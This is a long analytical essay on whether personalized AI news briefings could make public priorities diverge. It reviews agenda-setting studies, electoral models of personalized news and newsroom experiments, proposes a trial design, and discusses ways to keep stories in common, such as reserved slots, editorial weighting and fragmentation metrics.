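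AI summaries can also change opinions. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people viewed mock search results on four publicly debated topics, with or without an AI summary. Some summaries stressed benefits and others harms. People's attitudes, intentions and support for policies moved toward the position in the summary they saw. An assistant that stressed harms to some users and benefits to others could therefore lead them to different opinions on an issue, though they might still agree on how important it is.

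The experiment closest in design to what is needed was about personal relationships, not news. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots, and 992 of them completed a conversation on each of five days. One chatbot knew nothing about the user, another had summaries of the earlier conversations, and the third had a profile based on a long questionnaire. The researchers measured attitudes and behavior toward the chatbot and its advice.

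Participants noticed the personalization, but it had little effect on most outcomes. It did not make them feel closer to the chatbot, regret sharing information with it more, or accept more of its impossible suggestions. Participants felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, whichever version they had. Without a comparison group, researchers could easily have attributed that change to personalization. Personalized news could still change people's priorities, because someone can feel no closer to an assistant and still start to worry about the problems it mentions every morning.

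After the first session, before the chatbot with memory had any memories to use, both personalized groups were less willing to follow advice. Akbulut and colleagues think this may be because both chatbots had instructions on how to personalize, while the third did not. An experiment on news would have to keep such instructions the same for everyone. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of the instructions for the effect of the user's record.

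### The missing trial

CJR, a journalism review published at Columbia University, called for urgent research on how chatbots' memory affects the news people see. We also can't tell whether differences between summaries lead to differences between people's priorities, because none of these studies randomly gave some people personal summaries and others a common one, and then tracked which problems they thought important.

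Such a trial could give volunteers a short news briefing every morning for six months. That is about the upper end of Stone and McCombs's estimate of how long an issue needs coverage before it reaches the public's top concerns, and it would include quiet weeks as well as major events. Researchers could run the assistant themselves, with the same model, search index and length of briefing for everyone. They would randomly assign participants to four groups:

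| Group | Daily briefing |
|---|---|
| Common | The same stories in the same words for everyone |
| Common stories, personal wording | The same stories, rewritten to suit each person's record |
| Personal | Stories selected and written to suit each person's record |
| Swapped | The news another participant's assistant selected, without that person's private details |

The second group would show whether wording alone makes a difference. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) warns that two readers counted as seeing the same story may receive "materially different information" if AI rewrites it for each reader. Researchers would therefore have to save every briefing and compare their facts and aspects as well as their lists of stories.

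Comparing the swapped group with the personal group would distinguish between two explanations for any divergence in people's priorities. Priorities might diverge simply because people read about different things, or because each person's briefing keeps returning to what that person already cares about. In the first case, the swapped group should diverge about as much as the personal group. In the second, only the personal group should diverge strongly.

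Participants would name up to five of the country's most important problems in their own words before the trial, once a month during it, and a month after the briefings ended. The surveys should arrive at random times of day, because people questioned right after reading may just repeat the first story. The final survey would show whether any change lasted. If the change faded quickly, the briefings had probably made some problems easier to recall without convincing people that those problems mattered more.

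The main result would be the change since the start in how often two people in the same group name the same problem. Comparing each group's average concern about housing or crime could miss this change, because opposite shifts could cancel out. Suppose 30% of the common group name the leading issue, 20%, 15% and 10% name the next three, and 5% name each of five others. Two people then have a 17.5% chance of naming the same issue first. If personal briefings reduced the leading issue's share to 24% and spread the other six points evenly over the five smallest issues, that chance would fall to 14.9%. With 1,000 people in each group, researchers would detect a drop of this size about nine times out of ten.

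Researchers would need to recruit more people than that. In the relationship-advice study, about 10% of those who finished the first session had dropped out by the fifth day, and far more would leave over six months. People might also quit a dull common briefing sooner than a personal one, and the groups would then no longer be comparable. They should therefore keep surveying everyone, including people who have stopped reading, and record which briefings each person opened and what other news they followed.

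The trial should also check that the briefings can influence priorities at all. For a few weeks, researchers could add true stories about a little-covered problem, such as river pollution, to the briefings of a randomly chosen half of the common group. If that half did not become more concerned about river pollution, a finding that personal briefings had not divided people would mean little, because participants might have ignored their briefings.

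Even a well-run trial, like the experiments on social media feeds, could miss effects on a whole society. If most people in a country relied on personal briefings, friends and coworkers could no longer fill in the stories that a person's assistant had left out.

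## What democracies gain and lose when public priorities diverge

If a trial showed that personal summaries make people's priorities diverge, we would still have to ask whether this harms democracy. Divergence is different from polarization, because people can have different priorities without disagreeing about facts or disliking the other party. Two neighbors might vote for the same party and accept the same statistics on rents and crime, but one thinks housing is the country's main problem and the other thinks crime is. Two other people might both name immigration as the main problem, but dispute how many immigrants arrive each year and despise each other's parties.

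Experiments have changed people's priorities or factual beliefs without changing their other political attitudes. Switching to X's algorithmic feed changed users' priorities but not their hostility toward the other party, and readers of the German news site Focus Online changed their beliefs about the crime rate without changing their opinions on policing. Evidence that AI makes people better informed or less hostile therefore can't show that they share an agenda. A country of well-informed, friendly citizens could still have trouble governing itself if each of them worried about something different.

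### What a common agenda is supposed to do

One argument for a common agenda is that it gives strangers something to discuss. The media scholar Elihu Katz regarded television as the place where a nation gathered. In *And Deliver Us from Segmentation* (1996), he argued that the growing number of channels had all but ended such gatherings, except during occasional media events. He thought mass democracy was losing its "last common meeting ground" and saw no new medium likely to replace it. Five years later, Sunstein warned of the same loss if everyone read a personalized "Daily Me."

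People who have read different news may learn more from each other than two people who watched the same newscast. But they can't easily discuss what to do about a public problem if some of them have never heard of it. They can still talk about other shared interests, such as football, but those conversations don't help them decide how to run a country.

A second argument is that divergent priorities weaken accountability, because voters can punish a government only for failures they notice. In the New Haven experiments, viewers who had seen stories about a problem gave it more weight when they judged the president. A government that neglects hospitals risks losing a large share of its votes if the whole public is following the issue, but if voters are split evenly among twelve problems, with each following just one, the same neglect angers only about a twelfth of them.

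If the public watches only three of twelve problems, the government can neglect the other nine at little risk. When attention is divided among all twelve, each failure loses the government fewer votes, but every failure is noticed by some voters. Shared attention is therefore most valuable when a few problems matter far more than the rest, as in a war or a financial crisis.

*Electoral Accountability and Selection with Personalized News Aggregation* (2020) also presents a model in which personalized news has both harms and benefits. Voters with strong views get news that favors their own party, which makes them worse at telling good performance from bad. But because the two parties' supporters disagree, centrist voters decide the election, which could make politicians more accountable.

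### Knowing what other people know

The political scientist Michael Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2001) offers a different reason to value shared news. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, every student in a class already knows something, and a public announcement makes it common knowledge. Chwe argues that public rituals do the same by "letting audience members know what other audience members know" (quoted in *From weddings to football the value of communal activities*).

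Suppose 1,000 residents of a town have each learned from an AI assistant that their tap water is unsafe. Each would join a protest if at least 100 others came, but nobody knows whether anyone else has heard the news, so they may all stay home. If the local radio station then reports the problem, the residents learn nothing new about the water, but each can now expect others to come.

Nyhan (2005) uses Chwe's theory to explain why companies pay so much to advertise during the Super Bowl, the American football championship. A journalist had calculated that they could reach up to 60% more adults under 50 by buying advertisements on several other programs. But people who see an advertisement during the Super Bowl know that millions of others are seeing it too, which helps sell products that people want partly because others have them. By the same reasoning, personal summaries could remove this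 shared awareness even if they all led with the same story. Measured overlap would be perfect, but readers would not know that everyone was getting the story unless the summaries included that information.

Eric Arias tested this idea in 2013 in San Bartolomé Quialana, a small rural community in Oaxaca, Mexico. He and a local organization produced an hour-long audio soap opera designed to change attitudes toward violence against women, according to Kumar's *How Media Influence Social Norms*. CASBS, a research center at Stanford University, reports that people who listened to it at home on a CD showed no significant change in attitudes. The soap opera did have an effect when people heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings.

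This evidence comes from one close-knit village and concerns a social norm, whereas naming a national problem in a survey doesn't require coordinating with anyone. Common knowledge probably matters more for protests, boycotts and votes for new parties, where people are reluctant to act alone. It can also be local. *Local Media and the Shaping of Social Norms* (Gonzalez-Torres, 2022) studied a health campaign on community radio during Guinea's Ebola epidemic and suggests that local media may have particularly strong effects on norms because their information becomes common knowledge in a community. Polls can also tell people what others care about, but only if they see the results.

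### How many people must name an issue before a government acts

Divided priorities can weaken public pressure on a legislature. Suppose that it acts on an issue only when at least 20% of the public name it as the country's main problem. If people divide equally among three issues, each gets about 33% and all three reach the threshold. If they divide equally among twelve, each gets about 8% and none reaches it, even though the public as a whole is just as worried as before. Because each person names only one issue, no more than five can reach the threshold at once.

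Whether any issue passes depends on the size of the largest blocs, as it does with Neuman's lower threshold of 10%. If 24% of the public name housing and the rest divide equally among 19 other issues, the effective number of issues is about 11, nearly as many as in the second case, yet housing passes. The result also depends on how many problems a person can press at once. If everyone names three of the twelve issues and the issues are equally popular, 25% of the public name each issue and all twelve pass.

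Real legislatures don't follow such a strict rule. No category of answers reached 20% in Wagner's Gallup data for 2019, so under this rule Congress would have acted on nothing that year. But that July it passed a law to fund decades of compensation for people made ill by the September 11 attacks. Few Americans would have called this the country's main problem, but sick firefighters and police officers had campaigned for the law for years.

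In *Representation and Agenda Setting* (2004), Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner sorted answers to the most-important-problem question, congressional hearings and new laws from the whole postwar period into the same subject categories. The subjects of hearings matched the public's priorities closely over time, and the subjects of laws less closely. Congress also dealt with many more subjects at once than the public named. A threshold therefore seems more realistic for major laws, which need a majority and scarce floor time, than for hearings, which a single committee can hold. The match doesn't prove that Congress was following the public, since both may have responded to the same events.

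Small groups can also have influence out of proportion to their size. Suppose 8% of voters name an issue as a priority and a quarter of them would switch parties over it. If they all switch from one party to the other, 2% of voters move and the gap between the parties changes by four percentage points, enough to decide a close election. Twelve such groups could each win something from a government. But this kind of influence favors people who are organized and have time and money. Parties that satisfy one group after another may also never deal with a problem that affects everyone mildly.

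Politicians also respond directly to the news, without waiting for the public to react. *The Mass Media's Political Agenda-Setting Power* (Walgrave, Soroka and Nuytemans, 2008) compared the issues in Belgian news during the 1990s with those that parliament and the government took up. The media had some influence on both, though somewhat more on parliament, and the influence was stronger for crime and the environment than for the economy and foreign policy. If ministers keep reading the same newspapers, they may act on a common agenda that their voters no longer share. But ministers fear a front-page scandal mainly because voters will see it, so politicians have less reason to respond if most voters get personal summaries that leave it out.

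Politicians may also follow priorities that the media have changed. *How media incentives stoked the culture war* (Grossmann, 2025) presents research by Aakaash Rao and Shakked Noy on American cable news. They found that covering cultural conflicts brought channels viewers who would otherwise have watched entertainment, while covering economics lost them viewers. Where cable news reached more homes, people came to see crime, immigration, race and gender as more important relative to economics, and candidates eventually responded. This supports the claim that public priorities affect politics, but it gives little reason to want a common agenda chosen by outlets competing for an audience.

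### Better-informed individuals, worse collective decisions

Personalized news could help each reader and still leave everyone worse off. *Media Competition and Social Disagreement* (Perego and Yuksel, 2021) shows how this can happen in a model where news outlets have no political aims and compete for profit. Each outlet divides limited reporters and airtime among three aspects of a proposed policy. For a health care bill, these might be the quality of care, which everyone wants to improve, and the effects on the deficit and redistribution, which people disagree about.

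An outlet with no competitors can attract a wide audience by covering the quality of care. As competitors enter, each outlet aims at a narrower group and gives more coverage to that group's particular concerns. With enough outlets, every reader finds one that perfectly matches their interests, as in Sunstein's "Daily Me."

Readers can now judge better whether the bill is good for them. But in a large society one person's vote hardly affects the outcome, so each person depends mainly on how everyone else votes. People who have learned about the quality of care tend to support bills that are good for everyone, while those who have learned about redistribution support bills that are good for themselves, even if they may be bad for their neighbors. Perego and Yuksel prove that in a large enough society, the harm from how others vote outweighs the benefit of judging bills better for oneself, and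 that lower news prices don't make up for it.

The result depends on people wanting different things and having limits on how much they can learn. An AI assistant would loosen those limits if it helped someone understand both the quality of care and the deficit in the time it used to take to read about one of them. In many other models, competition between outlets benefits society, particularly when the outlets are partisan and competition makes them less biased.

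*Specialized Learning and Political Polarization* (Yuksel, 2021) models how parties choose platforms when voters learn mainly about the issues they care about most. In the model, parties prefer extreme policies and moderate them only to win votes. When voters specialize, their votes reflect their separate concerns more closely, so a party gains less support by moving toward the center. The platforms therefore move apart, although nobody's preferences have changed. If news instead reaches more people without becoming more specialized, the platforms move closer together.

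An AI assistant might inform a person who would otherwise have read nothing about an election, and also narrow what a keen reader learns. We can't tell from the model which effect is larger, but it does show why a rise in average political knowledge wouldn't settle the question.

### How personal news could move party platforms apart

Hu, Li and Segal (2019), in *The Politics of Personalized News Aggregation*, reach a similar result for candidates who care only about winning. In their model, candidates L and R each choose a position on a line from left to right. Voters on the left, in the center and on the right prefer the positions –t, 0 and t. They also want the candidate who is more fit for office. A voter's gain from choosing R over L is:

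gain = (how much closer R's policy is than L's) + ω

Here ω is +1 if R is the fitter candidate and –1 if L is. Before any news, both are equally likely.

Voters learn about ω only from a news aggregator, which makes money from their attention. The more the news changes their beliefs, the more effort it takes to read. Voters must read everything the aggregator offers them or none of it, and they read only if the chance of making a better choice is worth the effort.

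Because voters have only two choices, the most profitable news simply recommends one candidate. Any further detail would take effort to read without changing a vote. A reader who wasn't going to follow the recommendation could save the effort by not reading, so everyone who does read ends up strictly preferring the recommended candidate.

Personalized news is lopsided for voters with strong views. A right-wing voter would choose R without reading anything, so news is useful to this voter only if it sometimes makes a convincing case for L. Such a case takes a lot of effort to absorb, and if it came too often, the voter would stop reading. Most of the time, the news mildly favors R. Hu and colleagues call this pattern an "own-party bias" with an "occasional big surprise."

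In the simplest models of elections, a candidate gains votes by moving slightly toward the center, so both candidates move there. Here a slight move wins no votes, because every reader strictly prefers the candidate recommended to them. A candidate gains only by moving far enough to win over voters who have just read bad news about that candidate. The candidates can therefore hold different positions, as long as they are not so far apart that such a move would gain votes.

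If everyone gets the same broadcast, a candidate has to win over the voters in the center. With personalized news, the three groups can get different recommendations, and if the center isn't a majority, any group may decide the election. A candidate can then gain by winning over whichever group is easiest, which tends to pull the platforms together. But personalized news also suits each group better and can change its beliefs more, so its members may be harder to win over, which pushes the platforms apart.

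Either effect can be the larger one. Suppose the three groups are the same size, and the cost of reading equals the average squared change in the expected value of ω. The model then gives these limits on how far from the center the candidates can stand:

| Positions that left and right voters prefer | Candidates' limit with one broadcast | Candidates' limit with personal news |
|---|---|---|
| –0.02 and +0.02 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
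| –0.06 and +0.06 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

Personal news brings the platforms slightly closer together in the first row and moves them slightly apart in the second, where voters on the left and right have stronger preferences. Right-wing readers in the second row get news in favor of R about two-thirds of the time, which raises their estimate of the chance that R is fitter from 50% to 63%. The rest of the time, the news lowers it to 25%. Left-wing voters are the easiest for R to win over. They get news against R so routinely that it lowers their estimate only to 37%.

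Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in calculations that used another measure of attention. Personalized news was most likely to increase the distance between platforms when reading took more effort and voters had strong preferences.

The results depend heavily on readers getting a clear recommendation that they strictly prefer to follow. If fitness can take many values instead of two, a broadcast may sometimes leave voters undecided, and both candidates then move to the center. If following the news takes more effort for some groups than for others, personal news may only ever bring the platforms closer. The calculations above also assume that, given which candidate is fitter, each group's recommendation is independent of the others'. If the recommendations are correlated instead, the platforms either stay as far apart or move further apart. AI assistants that rely on the same few sources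 might create such correlation, so making people's news more alike wouldn't necessarily bring parties together.

More importantly for agenda setting, the news in this model is about the candidates' fitness rather than the country's problems. Voters always care about the same two things, so the model shows that personal news could affect party platforms without any change in the public agenda. It can't show what happens when one voter reads about housing and another about crime. Yuksel's model comes closer, but neither paper tests its model on real elections.

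### People the old agenda left out

A common agenda always leaves some problems out, and the people who chose it in the past were not typical citizens. The ideal of a single public debating its common affairs owes much to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of early modern Europe. *Media Multiplication and Social Segmentation* describes a rising merchant class in that period that felt able to debate public policy and expected those in power to listen. The paper suggests that the ideal may appeal to people today as a reminder of "a lost utopia."

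The American philosopher Nancy Fraser objected to that ideal in *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (1990), arguing that a single public leaves people with less power nowhere to work out among themselves what their problems are. Women, workers, people of color, and gay and lesbian people had therefore repeatedly formed "counterpublics" with their own publications and meeting places. American feminists developed terms such as "sexual harassment" in theirs, which named something many women had experienced but the national news had seldom treated as a public problem.

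There is a serious objection to judging an agenda only by how many people share it. If three issues dominate the news for decades, agreement may simply mean that everyone has learned to ignore the same people. Someone who asks an AI assistant about a rare disease or a minority language can get an answer without first persuading an editor that the subject matters. On this view, a more varied list of national problems could be more accurate.

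But Fraser's counterpublics gave people a place to withdraw and regroup, and also prepared them to take their case to the wider public. They can do this only if they can still reach that public. Sexual harassment became a national issue in the United States in 1991, when television networks carried Anita Hill's testimony against the Supreme Court nominee Clarence Thomas to millions of people who had not gone looking for it.

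Personal summaries also don't create counterpublics by themselves. The readers of a feminist journal knew that others were reading it, and could write to it, argue with it and meet one another. If 10,000 people each ask an assistant privately about the same kind of treatment at work, they may never discover that they share a problem. Unlike these separate conversations, a newsletter, forum or community radio station can bring a neglected group together.

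### Learning from news that suits the reader

Another argument for personalized news is that people learn more from news that suits them. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues tested this in *News Customization with AI* (2025) with an app they built, TailorMadeTimes. An AI model rewrote Associated Press articles to be, for example, simpler, more positive or more entertaining, but kept the same events and core facts. The researchers randomly assigned some American participants to choose how the app presented the news and gave each of the others one fixed version. Participants had a financial incentive to use the app for ten days and spent about four minutes a day on it.

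Many people chose news with less opinion when they could. People offered a "Facts Only" version spent 46% of their time on it and 18% on the default. When offered political versions, Democrats spent 24% of their time on the liberal one and Republicans spent 25% on the conservative one. People who could choose were more satisfied with the news than those who couldn't, but they knew no more about current events and were no more or less polarized.

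This counts against the claim that tailored news teaches people more, at least over a short period and when everyone has a reason to read. Tailoring may help more by attracting readers. In a separate experiment with 5,005 people, Chopra and colleagues found that offering customization raised downloads of the app by about 40%. People who read the news only because it is easy to understand may learn more than they would have otherwise. The app also shows that personalized news can cover the same events for everyone, since the researchers tailored only how it presented them.

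People also learn about as much from asking a chatbot their own questions as from searching the web, according to the British trials in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. The 1,147 people in the first trial rated how much they agreed with true and false statements before and after researching issues such as immigration and criminal justice. Those who used a chatbot finished 6–10% faster.

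Participants got better at telling true statements from false ones by an average of 0.26 on the researchers' scale, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02. But the uncertainty range for that difference ran from –0.09 to +0.13, so chatbots could have been about a third less effective than search or about half more effective. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences below 0.05 as negligible, but the trial was too small to confirm that the true difference was below that. In separate trials with 1,711 people, telling the chatbot to flatter or persuade users had no detectable effect on what they came to believe.

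These results weaken the fear that chatbots will leave voters misinformed, although the models in the trials are now old. They provide much less evidence about whether voters would still share an agenda, because the researchers chose the issues, as an editor would. If people chose their own issues, those worried about immigration could learn a great deal about it and still be unable to judge a prison bill that parliament was about to pass.

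## Designing personal summaries that keep some news in common

An AI assistant could tell voters about that prison bill by including it in everyone's briefing, regardless of what each person usually asks about. Several newspaper websites already combine a common agenda with a personal one, and researchers have tested some of the methods they use on real readers. These methods need adapting for assistants because assistants write their own text.

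### Reserving places in a briefing of eight items

In the simplest method, the assistant puts the same list of the day's main stories at the top of every briefing and fills the remaining places from the user's record. *Aftenposten*, a national newspaper in Norway, does something similar on its front page. According to *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026), the newspaper's editors choose the first four articles and three or four more further down, and software selects most of the others.

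Suppose a briefing has eight items and the assistant draws the personal ones at random from 200 stories. The overlap formula then gives these averages:

| Reserved places | Items chosen for the individual | Items two readers share | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.32 | 4% |
| 1 | 7 | 1.25 | 16% |
| 2 | 6 | 2.18 | 27% |
| 4 | 4 | 4.08 | 51% |

Reserving two of the briefing's eight places for common stories takes up a quarter of it, but most readers lose less than a quarter of the items they want, because the assistant drops the ones it ranked lowest. If the chance that a reader wants an item falls in equal steps from 40% for the first to 5% for the eighth, the briefing contains 1.8 wanted items on average. Replacing the last two with common stories that the reader has only a 2% chance each of wanting lowers the average to 1.69, a loss of 6%. A reader with the same starting average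 who was equally likely to want each of the eight items would lose 23%. Readers lose nothing if the assistant would have picked the common stories anyway.

This method needs a list of the main stories, which a news supplier may not provide. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes building POPROX, a daily newsletter of Associated Press articles used for research. The Associated Press sent the researchers ten leading stories for each of several subjects, but no overall list for the day. The researchers also found little published work on how to combine a "Top News" section with a "For You" section below it, though many news products show both. They settled for a single personalized list, partly because standard tests of recommenders can't easily score a newsletter with several sections.

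Places reserved for shared stories can also fail if they go to a different issue every day. Readers would know the same stories, but they might not see any one issue covered for the months it usually takes to become a public priority. Whoever fills the places has to keep track of issues as well as stories, and return to an issue such as a housing shortage when there is something new to report.

### Mixing importance with personal relevance

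A company can score each story separately on its general importance and its relevance to the user, then rank stories by a weighted average of the two scores instead of fixing places. *Aftenposten* tested this on the part of its front page that software fills. The general score combined a story's popularity, its recent performance, and a recency score that included a news value set by journalists. For half the readers in the test, predicted personal relevance made up 20% of the total.

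A small personal weight protects the biggest stories. If every score runs from 0 to 100 and personal relevance has a weight of 20%, relevance can add at most 20 points, while each point of lead in the general score adds 0.8. A story more than 25 points ahead of another on the general score therefore stays ahead for every reader. With a personal weight of 50%, almost no lead would guarantee this.

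The test ran for 34 days from late November 2023, with about 58,000 subscribers reading on their phones. Readers with personalization clicked on 60% of the articles they saw, compared with 52% for the others. They scrolled past fewer articles and clicked on about 1% more. The average number of different articles shown to the group each day rose from 142 to 245.

Holzleitner and colleagues count that last result as a success for the newspaper's public mission, because readers together explored more of its journalism, but it is a bad sign for a common agenda. If every article were equally likely to appear, the larger range alone would reduce the number of articles two readers share by about 42%. World and Norwegian news remained the two most-seen sections, but politics, which ranked ninth without personalization, fell out of the top ten, and football entered it. The analysis excluded articles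 that editors had placed by hand, so the common part of the page may have been unaffected. The results are a good argument for keeping that common part, since even a modest weight on personalization greatly widened the range of articles in the rest of the page.

*Aftenposten* also gave popularity twice the weight of the score that included journalists' judgment, so an important but dull story could easily rank low. *The New York Times* lets editors influence the ranking more directly. Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024) explains that editors can rank the stories eligible for a section of the home page, or software can estimate a story's importance from how long editors kept it in a prominent position. An AI company without a newsroom would have to get such rankings from someone else.

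### Guaranteeing a minimum

Editors at the *Times* can also overrule the ranking. They can pin a story at the top for all readers, or "boost" it so it starts at the top and moves down at a rate they set. Editors worried that the algorithm would bury some stories, so the newspaper added exposure minimums, which guarantee each story a certain number of displays before the algorithm takes over. Higher minimums can reduce how much people read overall, so the newspaper uses experiments to set them.

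An assistant could apply the same idea to public affairs. It would label each item by subject, count how many public-affairs items each user receives, and add one whenever the count falls too low. This would help people whose chats never mention politics. But a minimum for a subject doesn't ensure that people get the same news. If the assistant picks one public-affairs item per briefing at random from 40 stories, two readers get the same one only 2.5% of the time. A minimum for a particular story works better, provided it counts the people who see the story rather than the number of times it is displayed, since frequent visitors could account for many of the displays.

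### Searching widely before writing

These methods only work if the assistant finds the main stories. In *Towards Multi-Aspect Diversification of News Recommendations Using Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Reiter-Haas and Lex (2025) propose making AI summaries more diverse by retrieving a varied set of articles before the model starts writing, though they had not yet tested this. They want the articles to vary in framing as well as topic, because a list that covers both climate and immigration can still present both from a single angle.

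An assistant that searches more widely can improve its summary of a story about hospital pay without telling the reader about any other news. Wider searching could even reduce the overlap between users' summaries if the assistant searched in a different direction for each user. To keep some news in common, the assistant also has to run the same search for every user, such as one for the top stories on the country's main news sites, and include at least one of the results in each summary.

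Each reader can get more varied news without readers having less of it in common. *D-RDW* (2025) compared recommenders on Danish news data and found that its own method, which builds each user's list to match a chosen mix of news, was among the three with the least fragmentation of stories across users. This may be because the method pulls everyone's list toward the same mix.

### Explaining a common story to different people

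An assistant could also give everyone the same story but explain it to suit each reader, as with the budget story for the nurse and the truck driver. This makes common news more useful, but each explanation may leave out different facts.

*How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* measured how much these versions differ. Its researchers had four AI models adapt 12 news articles from Germany, Australia and China for five audiences, such as young people who get their news on social media, older radio listeners and specialists. A researcher and a journalist picked out two to four facts they considered essential in each article, and the versions kept only about 75% of them, though no omission changed an article's main idea. Telling the models to change only the form, not the facts, raised the figure by 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model. One of the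 German articles reported on a policy for converting vacant buildings into housing. A version for young readers described the policy but left out that safety requirements would stay in force, a fact that the version for people still learning the language included.

The 16 media professionals interviewed for the same study were generally willing to let AI change a story's length, language or format, but not its meaning. In practice, it is hard to change one without the other. A producer at a German public broadcaster said that "they opened their shops again" is neutral, while "they could open their shops again" can suggest that someone had attacked them. Editors also can't check every version when there are thousands.

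One solution is to write a short core paragraph of essential facts, have an editor check it, and send everyone the same text. The assistant then adds a sentence or two for each reader. The core paragraph should also cover why the story matters to the country, not just to the reader.

Experiments on online discussion suggest that common wording could have an effect of its own. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on simulated social media platforms. People who saw AI summaries wrote better comments, with wording closer to the summary's. If news summaries work the same way, a common paragraph could give people common terms for a problem, while separate versions could lead them to describe it differently. But AI summaries also made people engage less with the discussions, so a common summary might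 lead people to talk to one another less.

### Telling readers what others have seen

An assistant could count how many users received each story and tell readers when a story was widely shared, with a line such as "Nine out of ten readers received this today." People could rely on the line only if it were accurate. Adding it would not push any stories out of the briefing. It could also make the story seem more important, as Bryanov's experiment suggests, in which a "top stories" label strengthened a feed's agenda-setting effect.

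Notices based on clicks are riskier because they send more readers to stories that are already popular, which makes those stories look even more popular. A count of how many people received a story avoids this, but readers learn little from it about what others read.

Another kind of notice lists what the assistant left out. After choosing the eight items, the software would compare them with the day's main stories and print the missing headlines at the end. Five headlines take up little space, and a reader can ask about any of them. The list fails if people stop reading before they reach it, which they may do every day once they learn where the personal part ends.

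### Measuring whether a design works

Most companies judge recommenders by clicks. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) proposes five measures based on what news is supposed to do in a democracy. The measures draw on four models of democracy described by co-author Natali Helberger. In the liberal model, people know best what news they need. In the participatory model, news should equip people to take part in public life, and in the deliberative model, it should confront them with opposing views. In the critical model, it should amplify people whom the powerful ignore.

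| Measure | What it compares | What the models call for |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | A user's recommendations and past reading | A close match in the liberal model; in the participatory one, a match in difficulty more than in topic |
| Fragmentation | The stories recommended to different users | Low in all but the liberal model |
| Activation | The emotional strength of recommended and available articles | Low in the deliberative model, high in the critical one |
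| Representation | The mix of opinions in recommendations and a target mix | Opinions in proportion to their support (participatory), equally (deliberative), or with unpopular ones favored (critical) |
| Alternative voices | How often recommendations mention people from minority groups and others | High in the critical model |

Vrijenhoek and colleagues leave the choice of model to each news organization. They note that even under the liberal model, a recommender must inform people about prominent issues at times such as elections. A later version puts all the measures on a scale from 0 to 1, and *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) stresses that no score is good or bad in itself.

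Fragmentation is the measure closest to the concern of agenda setting. It groups articles into "story chains", sets of articles about the same event or issue, so two people match if they read different reports of the same vote. It then compares their ranked lists:

fragmentation = 1 − (1 − s) × (A₁ + sA₂ + s²A₃ + …)

Here A₁ is the share of stories the two lists have in common in their first place, A₂ the share in their first two places, and so on. The number s, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly lower places lose weight. A score of 0 means the lists are identical, and 1 means they have no stories in common. The score for a whole service is the average over all pairs of users, or over a sample of pairs if there are too many to compare.

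Two eight-item briefings that share only two stories have an overlap of 25% wherever those stories appear, but their fragmentation depends on position. With s set at 0.8 and the weights rescaled to fit eight places, fragmentation is 0.31 if the shared stories come first in both briefings, in the same order. If they come last, it is 0.98, almost the same as for briefings with nothing in common. A company could therefore report high overlap while placing the common stories where few people look, and publishing fragmentation alongside overlap would expose this.

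The calculation works only if software can recognize when two texts are about the same event. *Improving and Evaluating the Detection of Fragmentation in News Recommendations* (Polimeno, Reuver and colleagues, 2023) tested several ways of grouping 1,394 articles about ten events. Software that compared the articles' meaning did much better than an earlier method that compared their words, but low fragmentation was still hard to detect. This is a serious weakness here because a successful common core would show up as low fragmentation. AI assistants describe the same event in many different words, and if the software counts those accounts as separate stories, people's news will look less alike than it is. A company could avoid the problem by having the assistant label each item with its event before writing it.

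For generated text, auditors also need to compare the facts within each shared story. The newsroom study used the Jaccard distance, which is the share of all the facts in two versions that appear in only one of them. The average distance between versions for different audiences ranged from 0.21 to 0.29 across the four models. If each version had kept a random 75% of the essential facts, the average would have been about 0.40, so the models tended to keep the same facts for different audiences. The study described each audience in a single phrase, and summaries from assistants that draw on months of someone's conversations might differ more.

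### Whether people would read the common part

The best evidence that prominence works comes from a seven-day experiment with a British news app, which took new articles each day from several major British outlets (Mattis, 2024). In *Nudges for News Recommenders*, Mattis, Heitz and colleagues (2025) gave environmental stories prominent positions and highlighted them visually. People selected these stories more often, spent longer reading them and remembered more of their content. Automatically rewriting environmental articles in simpler language had no significant effect. Neither change made people less satisfied with the app.

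For an assistant's designers, this suggests that position may matter more than simple wording. But the experiment combined position with highlighting, lasted only a week, and did not test whether people came to think the environment was more important. Testing whether they remembered a story would not show this, since viewers in the New Haven experiments who recalled more stories did not change their priorities more. Mattis's dissertation, *Nudging news engagement* (2025), concludes that such nudges have potential but are "by no means a silver bullet".

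People may tire of the common stories when these are grim. In *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study, an engineer who builds news recommenders linked too many articles about wars to "a decline in the visits per user." A long war could occupy a reserved place for months. But *Aftenposten*'s least active readers concentrated their clicks the most on popular articles. Holzleitner and colleagues suggest that these readers open the app mainly to catch up on the big news, so common stories may be what attracts them.

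If 20% of users switched off the two common stories, the average number of items that two people share would drop from 2.18 to about 1.5. The loss would probably fall mostly on people with little interest in public affairs, whom the common stories are meant to reach. But since few people customize their news, most would probably keep the common stories if they were on by default. An assistant could also let users shrink the stories to headlines instead of removing them. According to Higley and colleagues, many newsletter readers only look at the headlines. A company that counted clicks would conclude that these people had skipped the common stories, when they may have learned the main point of each.

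### Who chooses the common stories

In the example with two reserved places, whoever fills them chooses only a quarter of each briefing but about 92% of the items two readers share (2 of 2.18). That makes the places valuable to governments, advertisers and campaigners, so the method of filling them has to withstand their pressure.

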